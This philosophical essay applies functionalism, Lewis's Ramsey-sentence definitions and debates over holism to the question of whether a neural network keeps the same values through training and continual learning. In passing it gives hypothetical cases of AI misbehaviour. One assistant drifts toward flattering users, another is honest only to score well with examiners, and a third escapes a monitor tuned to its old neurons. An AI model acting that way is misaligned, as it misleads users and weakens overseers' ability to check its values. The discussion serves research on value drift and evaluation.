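# Functional Role, Holism and When a Neural Network Keeps the Same Values

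## What it means for a network to keep the same value

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. Networks that learn from text now answer questions, write software and carry out other tasks, and their developers train them to favour some outcomes over others, such as true answers over false ones. Researchers often say that such a network has learned a value. Further training changes the numbers again, and whether the network then still has the same value depends on what a value is. Functionalism, a long-standing position in the philosophy of mind, identifies a mental state by what causes it, what it interacts with and what it brings about.

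The position is difficult to apply to networks because almost any change to a network's weights slightly alters what every part of it does. Read strictly, the position therefore implies that each round of training replaces every value. AI safety writers use the term "value drift" for unintended shifts in values or goals over time, and *Value Drift*, a glossary page on the internet forum LessWrong, applies it to both people and AI systems. The term is useful only if some values survive training unchanged.

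### Weights, activations and updates

Suppose an assistant model, a network that reads text and produces a reply piece by piece, values honesty. A user asks it for a job reference saying that a former colleague ran a team of ten, but earlier messages show that the colleague never ran a team. The assistant leaves out the claim and offers a true sentence about the colleague's work instead.

In simplified form, such a network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone trains the network further. The units' outputs, called activations, last only while the network is processing a particular text. The request for a reference produces different activations from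 a request for a soup recipe.

A layer with three units produces three activations at a time, say 5, 0 and 2, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The set of all possible points is the layer's activation space, which in a large model has thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions, such as 0.6, 0.8 and 0. To find how far a point lies along the direction, we multiply the two lists term by term and add the results: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. Researchers look for directions along which this number tracks something of interest. In the assistant, the number for one direction might be high whenever the next words would assert something false, and weights in later layers might then make those words less likely. If so, the activations change with the text, and the lasting part of the assistant's honesty is in the weights that produce the high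 number and the weights that act on it.

A training step changes the weights. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network did. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and moves the weight accordingly:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, w is the weight and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. An update is one such change to the weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate example replies, and the loss falls as it gives those replies a higher probability. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models with between 3 and 8 billion weights on two collections of examples, WildChat (real conversations)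 and Alpaca (machine-written instructions and replies). They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps with WildChat and every 100 steps with Alpaca, so they could put the same questions to a model at successive points in its training.

### A value, a choice, a belief and a principle

A value here is a lasting state of a system that ranks outcomes and steers its choices across many situations. Leaving one false sentence out of a job reference is not enough to show that the assistant values honesty. It might have done so from a narrow habit about such references, or by chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the assistant values honesty, that should also affect what it says when code it wrote fails a test, or when a user plainly hopes to hear that a weak business plan is sound.

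Bhatia and colleagues build this contrast into their measurements by calling the position a model takes in one reply a stance, and treating a value as the hidden position behind many replies. For each of eleven topics, they asked fifty questions, collected five replies to each, used a second model to sort the replies into support, neutral and oppose, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Their notion of a value requires less than the definition above, because an average over replies records a pattern in what the model writes. It doesn't show which internal state produces the pattern, or whether that state would also guide the model when it is carrying out a task rather than giving an opinion.

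Beliefs differ from values in what they represent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a common usage in philosophy and computer science, in which beliefs represent what things are like, while desires represent a target state or rank several possible states. Values are like desires in this respect. If the assistant learns that the colleague did run a team after all, it will write the sentence it had left out, and its honesty will have played the same role both times. Beliefs about what is valuable are harder to tell apart from values. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have states that function like pleasure and displeasure, distinguishes desires and preferences from judgements about value. For example, a model could rate honesty highly in every ethics quiz and still choose its words to please the reader.

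Stated principles are different again, because they can exist outside the network. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it covers honesty under the heading of being broadly ethical. Anthropic uses the document in training, but according to its preface, Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Anthropic could rewrite the text without changing the weights of any released model, or retrain a model without changing the text.

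It is disputed whether present models have values in the full human sense, partly because their answers may not be stable enough. *Can AI systems have free will?* acknowledges that a language model may answer inconsistently when the user or the wording changes, and a system whose answers varied at random would have no lasting ranking to keep or lose. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but they find the evidence for stable, goal-promoting action less decisive. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which discusses programs that use a language model to plan and act, functionalism cannot determine whether a system has beliefs and desires until someone specifies which functional role counts. These programs can qualify if the role consists only of dispositions to behave and reason in certain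 ways, but they may not if it comes from the detailed findings of human psychology, because their inner constitution is so unlike ours.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether these states are real beliefs and desires. We can still ask whether training preserves a network's values, because a state that ranks outcomes and steers choices can persist or change whether or not it is a real desire.

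### Role and realizer

Some things are what they are because of their composition. A diamond is a carbon crystal with a particular lattice, and cubic zirconia would not become diamond by matching its hardness and clarity. A mousetrap, by contrast, can be a spring, a pot of glue or a box, provided that it catches or kills mice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses these two examples to introduce the claim that mental states are more like mousetraps than like diamonds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that physically very different organs likewise count as hearts so long as they circulate blood in a living organism.

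A state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects within a system. Pain is the textbook example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the pain and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. The realizer is the physical or computational state that plays the role in a given system. Pain's realizer may be the activity of certain nerve fibres in humans and a different state in octopuses.

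The role of the assistant's honesty might be roughly described as follows. The state is triggered when the assistant is about to assert something false. It interacts with the assistant's beliefs about what is true and how the user will interpret the words, and it makes the assertion less likely, even if the user will approve less as a result. The realizer would be particular weights and the activations they produce. A second assistant trained from different random weights could use another direction in another layer and still fit the description.

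A state's functional role includes its inner causes and effects as well as visible behaviour. Behaviourists tried to define mental states without the inner part, and their critics objected that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. An assistant could likewise avoid false claims because it values a good mark from examiners above everything else and treats any conversation as a possible examination. Its replies might match an honest assistant's word for word. But the state behind them would be connected differently to the rest of the system, so a functionalist would count it as a different value.

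Functionalists disagree about what "pain" names. Role functionalists say it names the property of being in some state that plays the pain role. Realizer functionalists say it names the state that plays that role, which in humans might be nerve activity. Suppose that further training changes which weights keep the assistant from stating falsehoods. The assistant has kept its honesty on the role reading, while on the realizer reading a different state now plays the role the earlier one played. Many functionalists prefer the role reading because it allows creatures that are built differently to share a mental state. Opponents reply that the realizer seems to do all the causing, which leaves the role with no effects of its own.

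Neither side has yet said how much detail belongs in a role. A mousetrap with a slightly weaker spring is still a mousetrap. If mental roles are defined in fine detail, creatures whose states share only the rough causal pattern of ours would not share our mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this objection as a charge of "chauvinism". Successive checkpoints of one network resemble each other in the same rough way. David Lewis's method of turning a psychological theory into definitions makes roles exact, but their level of detail depends on the theory used.

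### Sameness of kind and continuity of one state

"The same value" can mean a value of the same kind or a single value that persists over time. Two mousetraps from one production line are the same kind of thing but are still two traps, whereas a mousetrap that rusts over the winter is one trap whose properties have changed. We can ask whether the assistant has a state of the same kind at an earlier and a later checkpoint, so that "values honesty" is true of it at both. We can also ask whether a single state has lasted from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, perhaps changing so that the assistant became stricter about white lies.

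The two answers can differ. If laboratories separately train assistants to value honesty, the assistants end up with the same kind of state, but there is no continuity between those states. Suppose instead that months of further training reward one network for agreeable replies, and that the state that once prevented falsehoods gradually comes to prevent only those that users would notice. Someone who followed the network through its checkpoints might trace a single state throughout, even though it would no longer be honesty by the end.

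Functionalism is a theory of what makes something a mental state of a particular kind. It does not specify when a state persists through change. So even if an update moves a state out of its old kind, it takes a further premise to conclude that the update "replaces" a value, in the sense that the old state ceases to exist and a new one begins. Something can change kind and continue to exist, as a tadpole does when it becomes a frog.

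An unbroken causal history is also not enough to show that a network has kept the same value, because each checkpoint develops from the previous one in small steps whether training preserves honesty or ruins it. Sameness of kind matters most to anyone who must decide whether to trust the assistant, while continuity matters more to someone who wants to explain the assistant's present honesty by the training it received a year ago.

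### Defining a change and detecting one

Detecting a change in values is a separate, practical problem. Bhatia and colleagues subtract the average probability of a stance at one checkpoint from the average at a later one and call the result the drift magnitude. When they fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral stance changed by only 0.01, while that of support rose by 0.15. They conclude that different training data give a model different values. But they also suggest that WildChat pushes models towards neutrality because its replies came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tended to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. A model that has learned to sidestep political questions may have changed little besides the way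 it answers.

The same researchers tested three methods of preference optimization, a later stage of training that steers a model towards the replies people prefer, and judged that on a standard dataset these methods changed the models' values only minimally. The largest shift among the results behind that judgement is a rise of 0.27 in support on climate change, well above the 0.15 that had counted as part of a distinct value profile. The measurements may be accurate in both cases, but they do not establish when a difference in stance becomes a difference in value.

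Researchers who look inside the network still need such a point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares behavioural tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards. It proposes methods to check whether the mechanism behind a model's refusals "survive[d] the last million updates", but concedes that no mature versions exist yet. Anyone who builds them will have to decide how much a mechanism can change and still count as having survived.

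### Systems that keep learning after release

For years developers did not have to ask whether a network kept the same values after release. They trained it, froze its weights, tested it and released it, and people used the network that had been tested until the next version came out. With continual learning, a system keeps adapting to experience after release, so the system people use may differ from the one that was tested. Much of this adaptation leaves the weights unchanged. A system can adapt to earlier turns of a conversation, or save notes and consult them later. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, puts systems whose parameters change with use on a separate level.

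Such systems have begun to reach the public. In March 2026 the software company Cursor described how it retrains Composer, its released coding model, on signals from users' interactions and can ship a new checkpoint every five hours. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method that extracts lessons from a model's interactions with users and trains them into its weights.

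Training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, since the same weights store both. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it or meant to change it. An assistant could become less honest in the same way if users reward flattering reports on their work.

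Not everything a network learns changes its values, however. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by a profile of its capabilities and its tendencies, such as honesty, and leave out particular facts, such as a customer's billing record. On this description, a system that memorises the record changes its internal state but keeps its character. Dividing the profile from particular facts already involves a judgement about which changes count as changes of character.

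Regulators would also need a usable way to judge whether a network has kept its values. One proposal from the Oxford group is a drift bound, under which a released system must be tested again if it moves more than a set, measurable distance from the version that evaluators tested. If the rule counted every change of weights as a change of values, Cursor's fastest pace of updates would require new tests more than thirty times a week. A rule that compared answers to a fixed list of questions could pass an assistant that was no longer honest outside tests. Whoever writes the bound has to choose what the distance measures, and measuring the distance between the roles of inner states requires an exact definition of a role.

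## The Ramsey–Lewis way of defining a state by its role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis built on an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey to give a method for defining the new terms of any scientific theory by the roles the theory describes. He applied the method to mental states in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). For a network, the method yields an exact condition that each checkpoint either meets or fails.

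### From a theory to a definition

Lewis illustrates the method with a murder mystery. A detective in a country house explains a death with a long story about X, Y and Z, in which X was once the victim's partner in a gold field, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Everything the listeners know about X, Y and Z comes from the story. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

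Lewis calls names like X the T-terms of a theory, because the theory introduces them. All the other words are O-terms, old words that the listeners already understood. In a theory of the mind, the mental words are the T-terms, and the O-terms describe stimuli, behaviour and causal relations. The method has four steps.

1. Write the theory as a single sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ]. The letters t₁ to tₙ stand for the T-terms, and T[ ] is the rest of the sentence, with a gap for each of them.
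2. Put a variable in each gap, which gives T[x₁, …, xₙ]. A variable is a placeholder, like X in a story that begins "there was someone, X, who…". Any list of n states that makes the formula true is a realization of the theory.
3. Add "there is" for each variable: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". This is the Ramsey sentence, and it is true if the theory has at least one realization.
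4. Define each T-term by its place. The first term, t₁, names the first state in the theory's only realization, t₂ names the second, and so on.

The Ramsey sentence of a psychological theory contains no mental words, but it implies every sentence without mental words that the theory implies, including all its predictions about behaviour. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) therefore calls it a "completely adequate okay surrogate" for the theory, where "okay" vocabulary gives philosophers no trouble.

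### A theory of honesty in four clauses

Take the assistant that leaves a false claim out of a job reference. A very small theory of its honesty needs three T-terms. H is the value it places on honesty, B is its belief that the sentence it is about to write is false, and P is the value it places on pleasing the user. The theory has four clauses:

1. If the conversation contradicts the sentence that the assistant is about to write, this tends to cause B.
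2. H and B together make the assistant less likely to write the sentence.
3. P makes the assistant more likely to write a sentence that the user has asked for.
4. When B is present, H weakens P's effect on that sentence.

In the example, the earlier messages show that the colleague never ran a team, so B occurs. The user has asked for the claim, and P makes the assistant more likely to write it. H and B together make the assistant less likely to write it, and H also weakens P's effect, so the assistant probably leaves the claim out.

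To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace H, B and P with x₁, x₂ and x₃:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ (a conversation that contradicts the next sentence tends to cause x₂ & x₁ and x₂ together make the assistant less likely to write that sentence & x₃ makes the assistant more likely to write a sentence that the user has asked for & when x₂ is present, x₁ weakens x₃'s effect on that sentence)

The words "honesty", "belief" and "pleasing" have gone. If we abbreviate everything inside the brackets as T[x₁, x₂, x₃], Lewis's definition of the honesty value is:

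H = ιx₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ ∀y₁ ∀y₂ ∀y₃ (T[y₁, y₂, y₃] ↔ (y₁ = x₁ & y₂ = x₂ & y₃ = x₃))

The symbol ι means "the one thing such that", ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "if and only if". The part that begins with ∀ ensures that only one set of three states fits. So H is the first of the only three states in the assistant that are related as the four clauses describe. The definitions of B and P differ only in picking out the second and third states.

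A realistic theory would need many more clauses. It would also need a better treatment of belief, since the assistant can believe indefinitely many things. Lewis suggests treating belief as a single state that relates a believer to propositions, much as temperature relates an object to numbers. The clauses here describe inputs and outputs as text, but they could instead refer to the colleague and the team themselves.

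Phrases such as "tends to cause" cover what would happen as well as what does happen. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, imagines someone who shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice and pairs the bucket's successive physical states with the states of a machine that tells odd counts from even ones. The pairing fits what happened, but the bucket does not realize the machine, because it would not have behaved correctly given different input. Likewise, a record of the assistant's past conversations cannot show that some state is H, because the state must also be one that would have opposed a false sentence in conversations that never took place.

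### Why the definitions are not circular

The four clauses describe honesty and a belief, each partly by its interaction with the other. If we had to define one before the other, we could never start. Lewis's method instead defines all the states together, much as simultaneous equations determine their unknowns. In x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, each equation contains both unknowns, but together they fix x as 7 and y as 3.

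In his later paper *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis makes the same point with three mental terms, L, M and N. The theory describes one complex role for three states at once, and M is the second state in a triplet that fills that role. Lewis calls such definitions a "package deal".

Defining the terms together also has a drawback, because they "stand or fall together". Suppose that further training removes the assistant's tendency to do what users ask, and nothing else. No state now fits the third place in the theory, so no three states realize it. Taken strictly, the definition implies that the assistant has lost its honesty and its belief along with its wish to please. Lewis accepts an even more extreme case. Suppose that common-sense psychology includes an indispensable clause that nobody ever believes they are in pain without being in pain. If someone's brain then produced the state that usually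 counts as the belief without the state that usually counts as the pain, that person would no longer be in any mental state at all. Lewis takes no position on whether there is such a clause, and he avoids most such results by letting a term name a state that nearly fits.

### When no state fits, or several do

If a theory has no realization, its theoretical terms refer to nothing. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance they called "phlogiston". Nothing comes close to fitting their theory, so we say there is no phlogiston. In the same way, if a developer retrained the assistant until none of its states were even roughly related as the four clauses require, the assistant would have no honesty value.

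A theory with several realizations is harder to deal with. Rudolf Carnap, whose work Lewis was revising, held that the terms then name the members of some realization or other. Lewis objected in 1970 that we would have no principled way to choose one, so he held that the terms name nothing. He thought scientists could reasonably hope for theories with only one realization. In *Reduction of Mind* he later preferred, at least sometimes, to call such a term ambiguous, as "the moon of Mars" is, because Mars has two moons.

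The condition applies within one system at a time, so two assistants can still have different realizers for honesty. But a single network could easily contain several states that fit. If a direction with the proportions 0.6, 0.8 and 0 satisfies the clause about making false sentences less likely, then one with 0.61, 0.79 and 0 probably does too, because "less likely" is a loose requirement. The assistant would then have no honesty value at any checkpoint under Lewis's original rule, however well it behaved. On the later view, "honesty" would be ambiguous between nearly identical directions, which is a much smaller problem.

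Researchers could restore uniqueness by tightening the theory, for example by requiring the direction with the largest effect or by stating exactly how much less likely the false sentence becomes. Lewis noted in 1970 that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. The second risk matters a great deal during training, because a clause exact enough to single out one state at one checkpoint may fit no state at the next.

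Some theories can't have a unique realization. If the whole theory is that two values each weaken the other's effect, any two states that fit it will also fit it in reverse order. Block raises this difficulty in *Troubles with Functionalism* with protons and antiprotons, whose roles in current physics mirror each other so closely that a Ramsey sentence can't distinguish them. The theory of honesty doesn't have this problem because only P makes requested sentences more likely.

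### The same role in different neurons

Lewis's definition makes H a name for whichever state fills the first place, so it is a definition for realizer functionalists. To get the role reading, we define what it is for a network to value honesty, following a schema that Block gives for pain:

N values honesty ↔ ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ (T[x₁, x₂, x₃] & N has x₁)

Here N is any network. The formula attributes a property to N without naming the state that gives N that property. The two definitions can give different results when training moves a role from one part of a network to another.

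Researchers have watched this happen with subject-verb agreement. English speakers write "the key to the cabinet is" but "the keys to the cabinet are", so a network that predicts the verb has to carry the subject's number past the word "cabinet". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the components that do this in Pythia-1b, an open language model, at checkpoints throughout its training. They mainly studied single neurons, but they also identified the attention heads involved, which bring information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. To test a head, they ran the model on the singular sentence with that head's activations copied from the plural one, or the other way round, and measured how far the model's preference moved to the other verb. They also replaced the activations with an average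 and measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared.

The model had learned the rule by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end of training. Two heads controlled the behaviour early in training, and a third controlled it later. Many of the neurons that register the subject's number stayed important, but they later sent their information through the third head.

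One theory, with a single clause, is that some state carries the subject's number to the point of prediction and makes the matching verb more likely. Its Ramsey sentence is true of the model both early and late, so a role functionalist would conclude that the model has the same property throughout. A realizer functionalist would say that the name of the number-carrying state refers to activity in two heads at first and in another head later, so one state has replaced another.

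If an update moved the assistant's honesty to different neurons in this way, both camps could agree that the assistant still values honesty. Lewis would deny only that the same state is responsible before and after the update. Block explains Lewis's view of pain by comparing "pain" to "the winning number", which picks out 17 in one lottery and 596 in another, though the two numbers have nothing else relevant in common. The change of state would still matter to someone who had built a monitor to read the old neurons, because those neurons would no longer be responsible for the assistant's honesty.

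How often this happens to values is unknown. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in another simple task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Over training, different attention heads took over parts of the computation while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Both tasks have one correct answer and a mechanism that researchers can describe in a few steps. A value that affects choices in many situations might be spread more widely across the network, and its role might change as its location does.

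Even in the grammar case, whether the role stayed the same depends on how much the theory includes. Pythia-1b's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, while its average margin in favour of the right verb rose slightly. A theory that specified either figure exactly would fit one checkpoint but not the other.

### Common sense, psychology or the whole network

Lewis's method turns a theory into definitions, but someone has to supply the theory. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) regards the choice of theory as the main puzzle about such definitions, since "nothing seems to decide which assumptions contribute" to them. For a learned value, there are three main candidate theories.

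Analytic functionalists use common sense to define mental states by their roles. Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes about mental states that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. Each would describe how someone who is in certain mental states and receives certain stimuli tends, with some probability, to enter other states and behave in certain ways. This approach suits programs that use a language model to plan and act, because they store their beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, whereas a value that training has built into the weights is not written out in this way. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the programs' designers intend the stored sentences to work as common-sense psychology describes, so a functionalism based on platitudes implies more or less directly that the programs have beliefs and desires.

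Platitudes can also be wrong. Lewis therefore required only that most of them be true, but then a state can qualify without satisfying the clause that matters. If any three of the four clauses about honesty were enough, an assistant whose honesty never weakened its wish to please would still qualify. Block adds that platitudes may fail to separate different states. Tannin gives wine a distinctive taste, but most people know nothing about what causes that taste or what it leads to, so common sense cannot define it. The clauses about honesty have a similar gap, since the assistant that cares only about examiners' marks could satisfy all four. We can close this gap by adding the common-sense platitude that honest agents stay honest when they are sure nobody will check. Common sense could help much less in defining a value that a network had learned and no human language had a word for.

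Psychofunctionalists take the theory from scientific psychology instead. Psychologists can use experiments to distinguish states that common sense treats as one, such as depression and listlessness, and can discard states for which there is no evidence. For the assistant, the relevant science would be a psychology of language models. It might show that one state keeps the assistant from misdescribing other people and another keeps it from exaggerating its own work, in which case the word "honesty" would refer to two values.

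A psychological theory also stops at some level of detail. Block compares the mind to a computer that has an instruction for adding 1. A program can explain how the computer multiplies, because it multiplies by adding repeatedly. But to explain how it adds 1, we need a wiring diagram. On this picture, psychology explains the mind down to its basic operations, and other sciences explain the wiring. But nobody has established which operations are basic in a large neural network. An attention head might be one, or it might be part of the wiring.

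Researchers would also have to decide which networks the psychology describes. If they base it on the first checkpoint alone, later checkpoints may not fit it because of differences unrelated to honesty. Block considers a "universal" psychology, which would start from an intuitive list of creatures with minds and look for generalizations true of most of them. If researchers did the same with all the checkpoints of one network, their theory would leave out whatever changed during training, and they would find the same value at every checkpoint even if training had ruined it.

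Researchers also cannot rewrite the theory at each checkpoint. If they redefined honesty after every update, comparing checkpoints would no longer show whether the network had kept what they were originally looking for. Lewis asked in 1970 whether scientific terms change their meaning whenever scientists revise a theory, and left the question open.

The remaining candidate is a complete description of the network. Lewis used complete descriptions to identify realizers, the states that fill the defined roles. In one of his examples, a short theory defines a machine's states by how they lead to one another, and a full account of the mechanism is then used to find out which mechanical states they are. If we instead form the Ramsey sentence of the full account, every detail of the mechanism becomes part of the definition.

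A network with one inner unit is enough to show the effect. The unit multiplies the input by 0.5, and the network multiplies the result by 2 to get its output. With x in place of the name of the unit's state, the complete theory is:

T[x]: x = 0.5 × input & output = 2 × x

An input of 4 gives x the value 2 and makes the output 4. Now suppose an update changes the second weight from 2 to 2.01. The unit still takes the value 2, but the output becomes 4.02. No state of the updated network can be both half of the input and half of the output, so the network no longer has the state that the theory defined, although the unit receives the same input as before and responds in the same way.

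The same happens in a large model, where the complete description contains billions of weights. The method replaces the names of inner states with variables but keeps the weights as exact numbers. Any update that changes the output for even one possible input, by any amount, makes the old Ramsey sentence false of the new network. The definition ignores which unit is which, so it would still apply if someone swapped two units along with all their connections, but it is otherwise as detailed as the network itself.

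Block describes the corresponding problem for people. One person who stubs a toe says "damn" and another says "darn". If the theory includes that difference, their pains have different roles, and so do their desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on. The two would therefore share almost no mental states. Block concludes that functionalists need to define mental states by less than the whole theory.

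## The argument that every update changes every value

A definition built from a complete description of a network stops fitting as soon as an update changes any of the network's outputs. Someone who identifies values by such definitions can therefore argue that training never leaves a value intact:

1. A value is whatever state plays a certain role.
2. That role is the state's full causal profile.
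3. In a densely connected network, any update alters every state's full causal profile.
4. States with different roles are different values.

It follows that every update replaces every value.

### From a changed weight to a new value

Premise 1 is functionalism applied to values, and premise 2 makes it strict. A state's full causal profile is everything that could cause it and everything it could cause, in all actual and possible conditions, with exact strengths. The profile of the assistant's honesty includes its general tendency to make false sentences less likely. It also includes the exact effect of honesty in one particular job reference, where it lowers the probability of a certain false sentence from 31 per cent to 2 per cent. If an update changes that 2 per cent to 2.01 per cent, the profile is different, and by premise 4 so is the value.

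Premise 3 depends on the structure of networks. A unit usually sends its activation to many units in the next layer, and each of those does the same, so a change to one weight can spread through much of the later computation. How far it spreads in real networks is an empirical question. The argument also assumes that no other state takes on the old profile after the update. This could happen if an update swapped two units together with all their connections, but a training step makes small adjustments to a huge number of weights at once, and we can ignore the chance that they add up to an exact swap.

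In some kinds of mind, premise 2 could be true without every update changing every value. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, imagines beliefs as sentences on a small screen inside the head. Someone who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates was a man will infer that Socrates was mortal. Otto also believes that all men are mortal, but he has never heard of Socrates, so he doesn't draw the conclusion. On the causal theories that Stich discusses, the two can still share the belief about all men, because Otto would draw the conclusion if he learned that Socrates was a man. These theories consider what a state would do in combination with other states, whether or not those are present. A person with such a screen could learn postal codes without changing the causal profile of any older belief, because each new sentence would go on an empty part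 of the screen. A neural network may have no equivalent empty space, because the weights that an update adjusts to store a postal code may also help produce the assistant's honesty. The argument therefore needs premise 3.

### The older debate about holism

Philosophers have argued about similar reasoning since the 1950s, mostly about beliefs and the meanings of words. Holism is the view that what a state is depends on its relations to all the other states of the system. Molecularism is the view that it depends on a limited set of those relations, which different systems can share, and atomism is the view that it depends on none of them. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example of a molecularist who takes "bachelor" to mean a man who has never married, which leaves out most of what people believe about bachelors, such as that they dislike commitment. A molecularist about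 values could define the assistant's honesty by the four clauses about false sentences and leave out everything else in the network. Atomism is harder to apply to values, because honesty affects the assistant's choices only together with a belief about which sentences are false.

Much of holism's influence comes from Quine (1951), who argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body". If a thermometer shows that a healthy-looking patient has a temperature of 45 degrees, the reading alone doesn't settle whether the doctor should give up the belief that the patient is well or the belief that the thermometer works. This is a claim about how evidence bears on beliefs. It leads to a view about what beliefs are only if we also assume that a statement's meaning consists in how we would test it. Quine also thought that people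 tend to "disturb the total system as little as possible". Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then finds none, will probably give up that belief and a few closely related ones. So we can accept that beliefs are tested together without accepting that each new belief changes all the others.

Functionalists can reach holism without assuming anything about evidence. Block points out that a person can have a policy of saying "darn" rather than "damn", so a theory of the whole mind has to mention the difference between the two people whose pains lead to these words, even though it looks too trivial for psychology. The difference then spreads from pain to the rest of the mind. Two checkpoints of the assistant could differ just as trivially if one declined a request with "I'm afraid I can't include that" and the other with "Sorry, I can't include that".

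Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) discuss the strongest version of the worry in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. This version, which the philosopher Peter Pagin named the "total change thesis", holds that any change in a language changes the whole language. They note that the thesis requires every word to help determine the meaning of every other, either directly or through a chain of other words. Premise 3 makes a corresponding claim about the states of a network.

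Stich in 1983 and Hilary Putnam in 1988 raised the problem for functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the worry is that people might not share any mental states, because they differ in how they reason, how they form beliefs and how their desires affect those beliefs. In one of Stich's examples, someone tells a sighted person and a blind person that there is a cat in the next room, and both believe it. It seems natural to say that they have acquired the same belief, although only the sighted person could have acquired it by seeing a cat. Stich thinks we would usually say the same even of Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, though he concedes that many people feel uneasy about such verdicts. The examples count against premise 2 as an account of what we ordinarily mean by "the same belief", but they don't settle whether a science of the mind should use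 a stricter standard.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) turned the problem into a general attack on holism. Bilgrami (1998) says in *Reference and Naturalism* that Fodor thinks anyone who gives up atomism will inevitably end up with holism. Fodor and Lepore objected that holism would rule out psychological laws, such as the law that believing you are in immediate danger causes your body to release adrenalin. If no two people have quite the same belief about being in danger, there is no single belief for the law to be about. Researchers who study neural networks would have the same trouble with a generalization such as "models that value honesty admit it when their code fails a test", because no two checkpoints would share the value it mentions.

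Block replies that a holist can still have laws that cover all goals without naming any. One of his examples is that someone who wants a goal and believes an action is required for it will try to perform that action. The law applies to two people even if they have no goal in common. A holist about values could similarly say that any value makes the outcomes it ranks highly more likely. But a developer couldn't use that law to learn how a certain kind of training affects honesty.

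### What happens to drift

The conclusion is especially awkward for anyone who studies value drift. If the assistant's honesty grew weaker between two checkpoints, the same value must have been present at both and had less influence at the later one. If the updates in between replaced that value with another, nothing grew weaker. We could report only that the network once had a state with one exact profile and now has a state with a different one, and we would have to report the same thing if training had made the assistant more honest or had only taught it a recipe.

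Holism about meaning raises a corresponding puzzle about how people can change their minds. Suppose a historian accepts Block's example sentence, "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon", then reads further and rejects it. She now draws different conclusions from the sentence and from others connected with it. If all these inferences help determine what the sentence means for her, its meaning has changed since she accepted it. So there is no single claim that she first thought true and later thought false, and she seems to have changed the subject instead of her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes the general threat as the loss of any distinction between a change of meaning and a change of belief. Holism about values would remove the distinction between a change in a value's strength and the arrival of a new value.

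In one respect, the argument's conclusion is harder to accept for values than for beliefs. A value is by definition a lasting state, but if the argument is sound, no state with a fixed role lasts more than one training step. A network in training would then have no values, and would acquire some only when its developers stopped updating it.

### Whether everything counts if there is no line

Few people would say that the difference between 2 per cent and 2.01 per cent matters to what the assistant values, so premise 2 is the obvious one to reject. The main argument for it is that there seems to be no principled way to separate the differences that matter from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the version about meaning. Some of the inferences we make with a word must be part of its meaning, and if some are, all are, so all are. Atomists usually deny that any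 are, while molecularists accept that some are but deny that all must therefore be.

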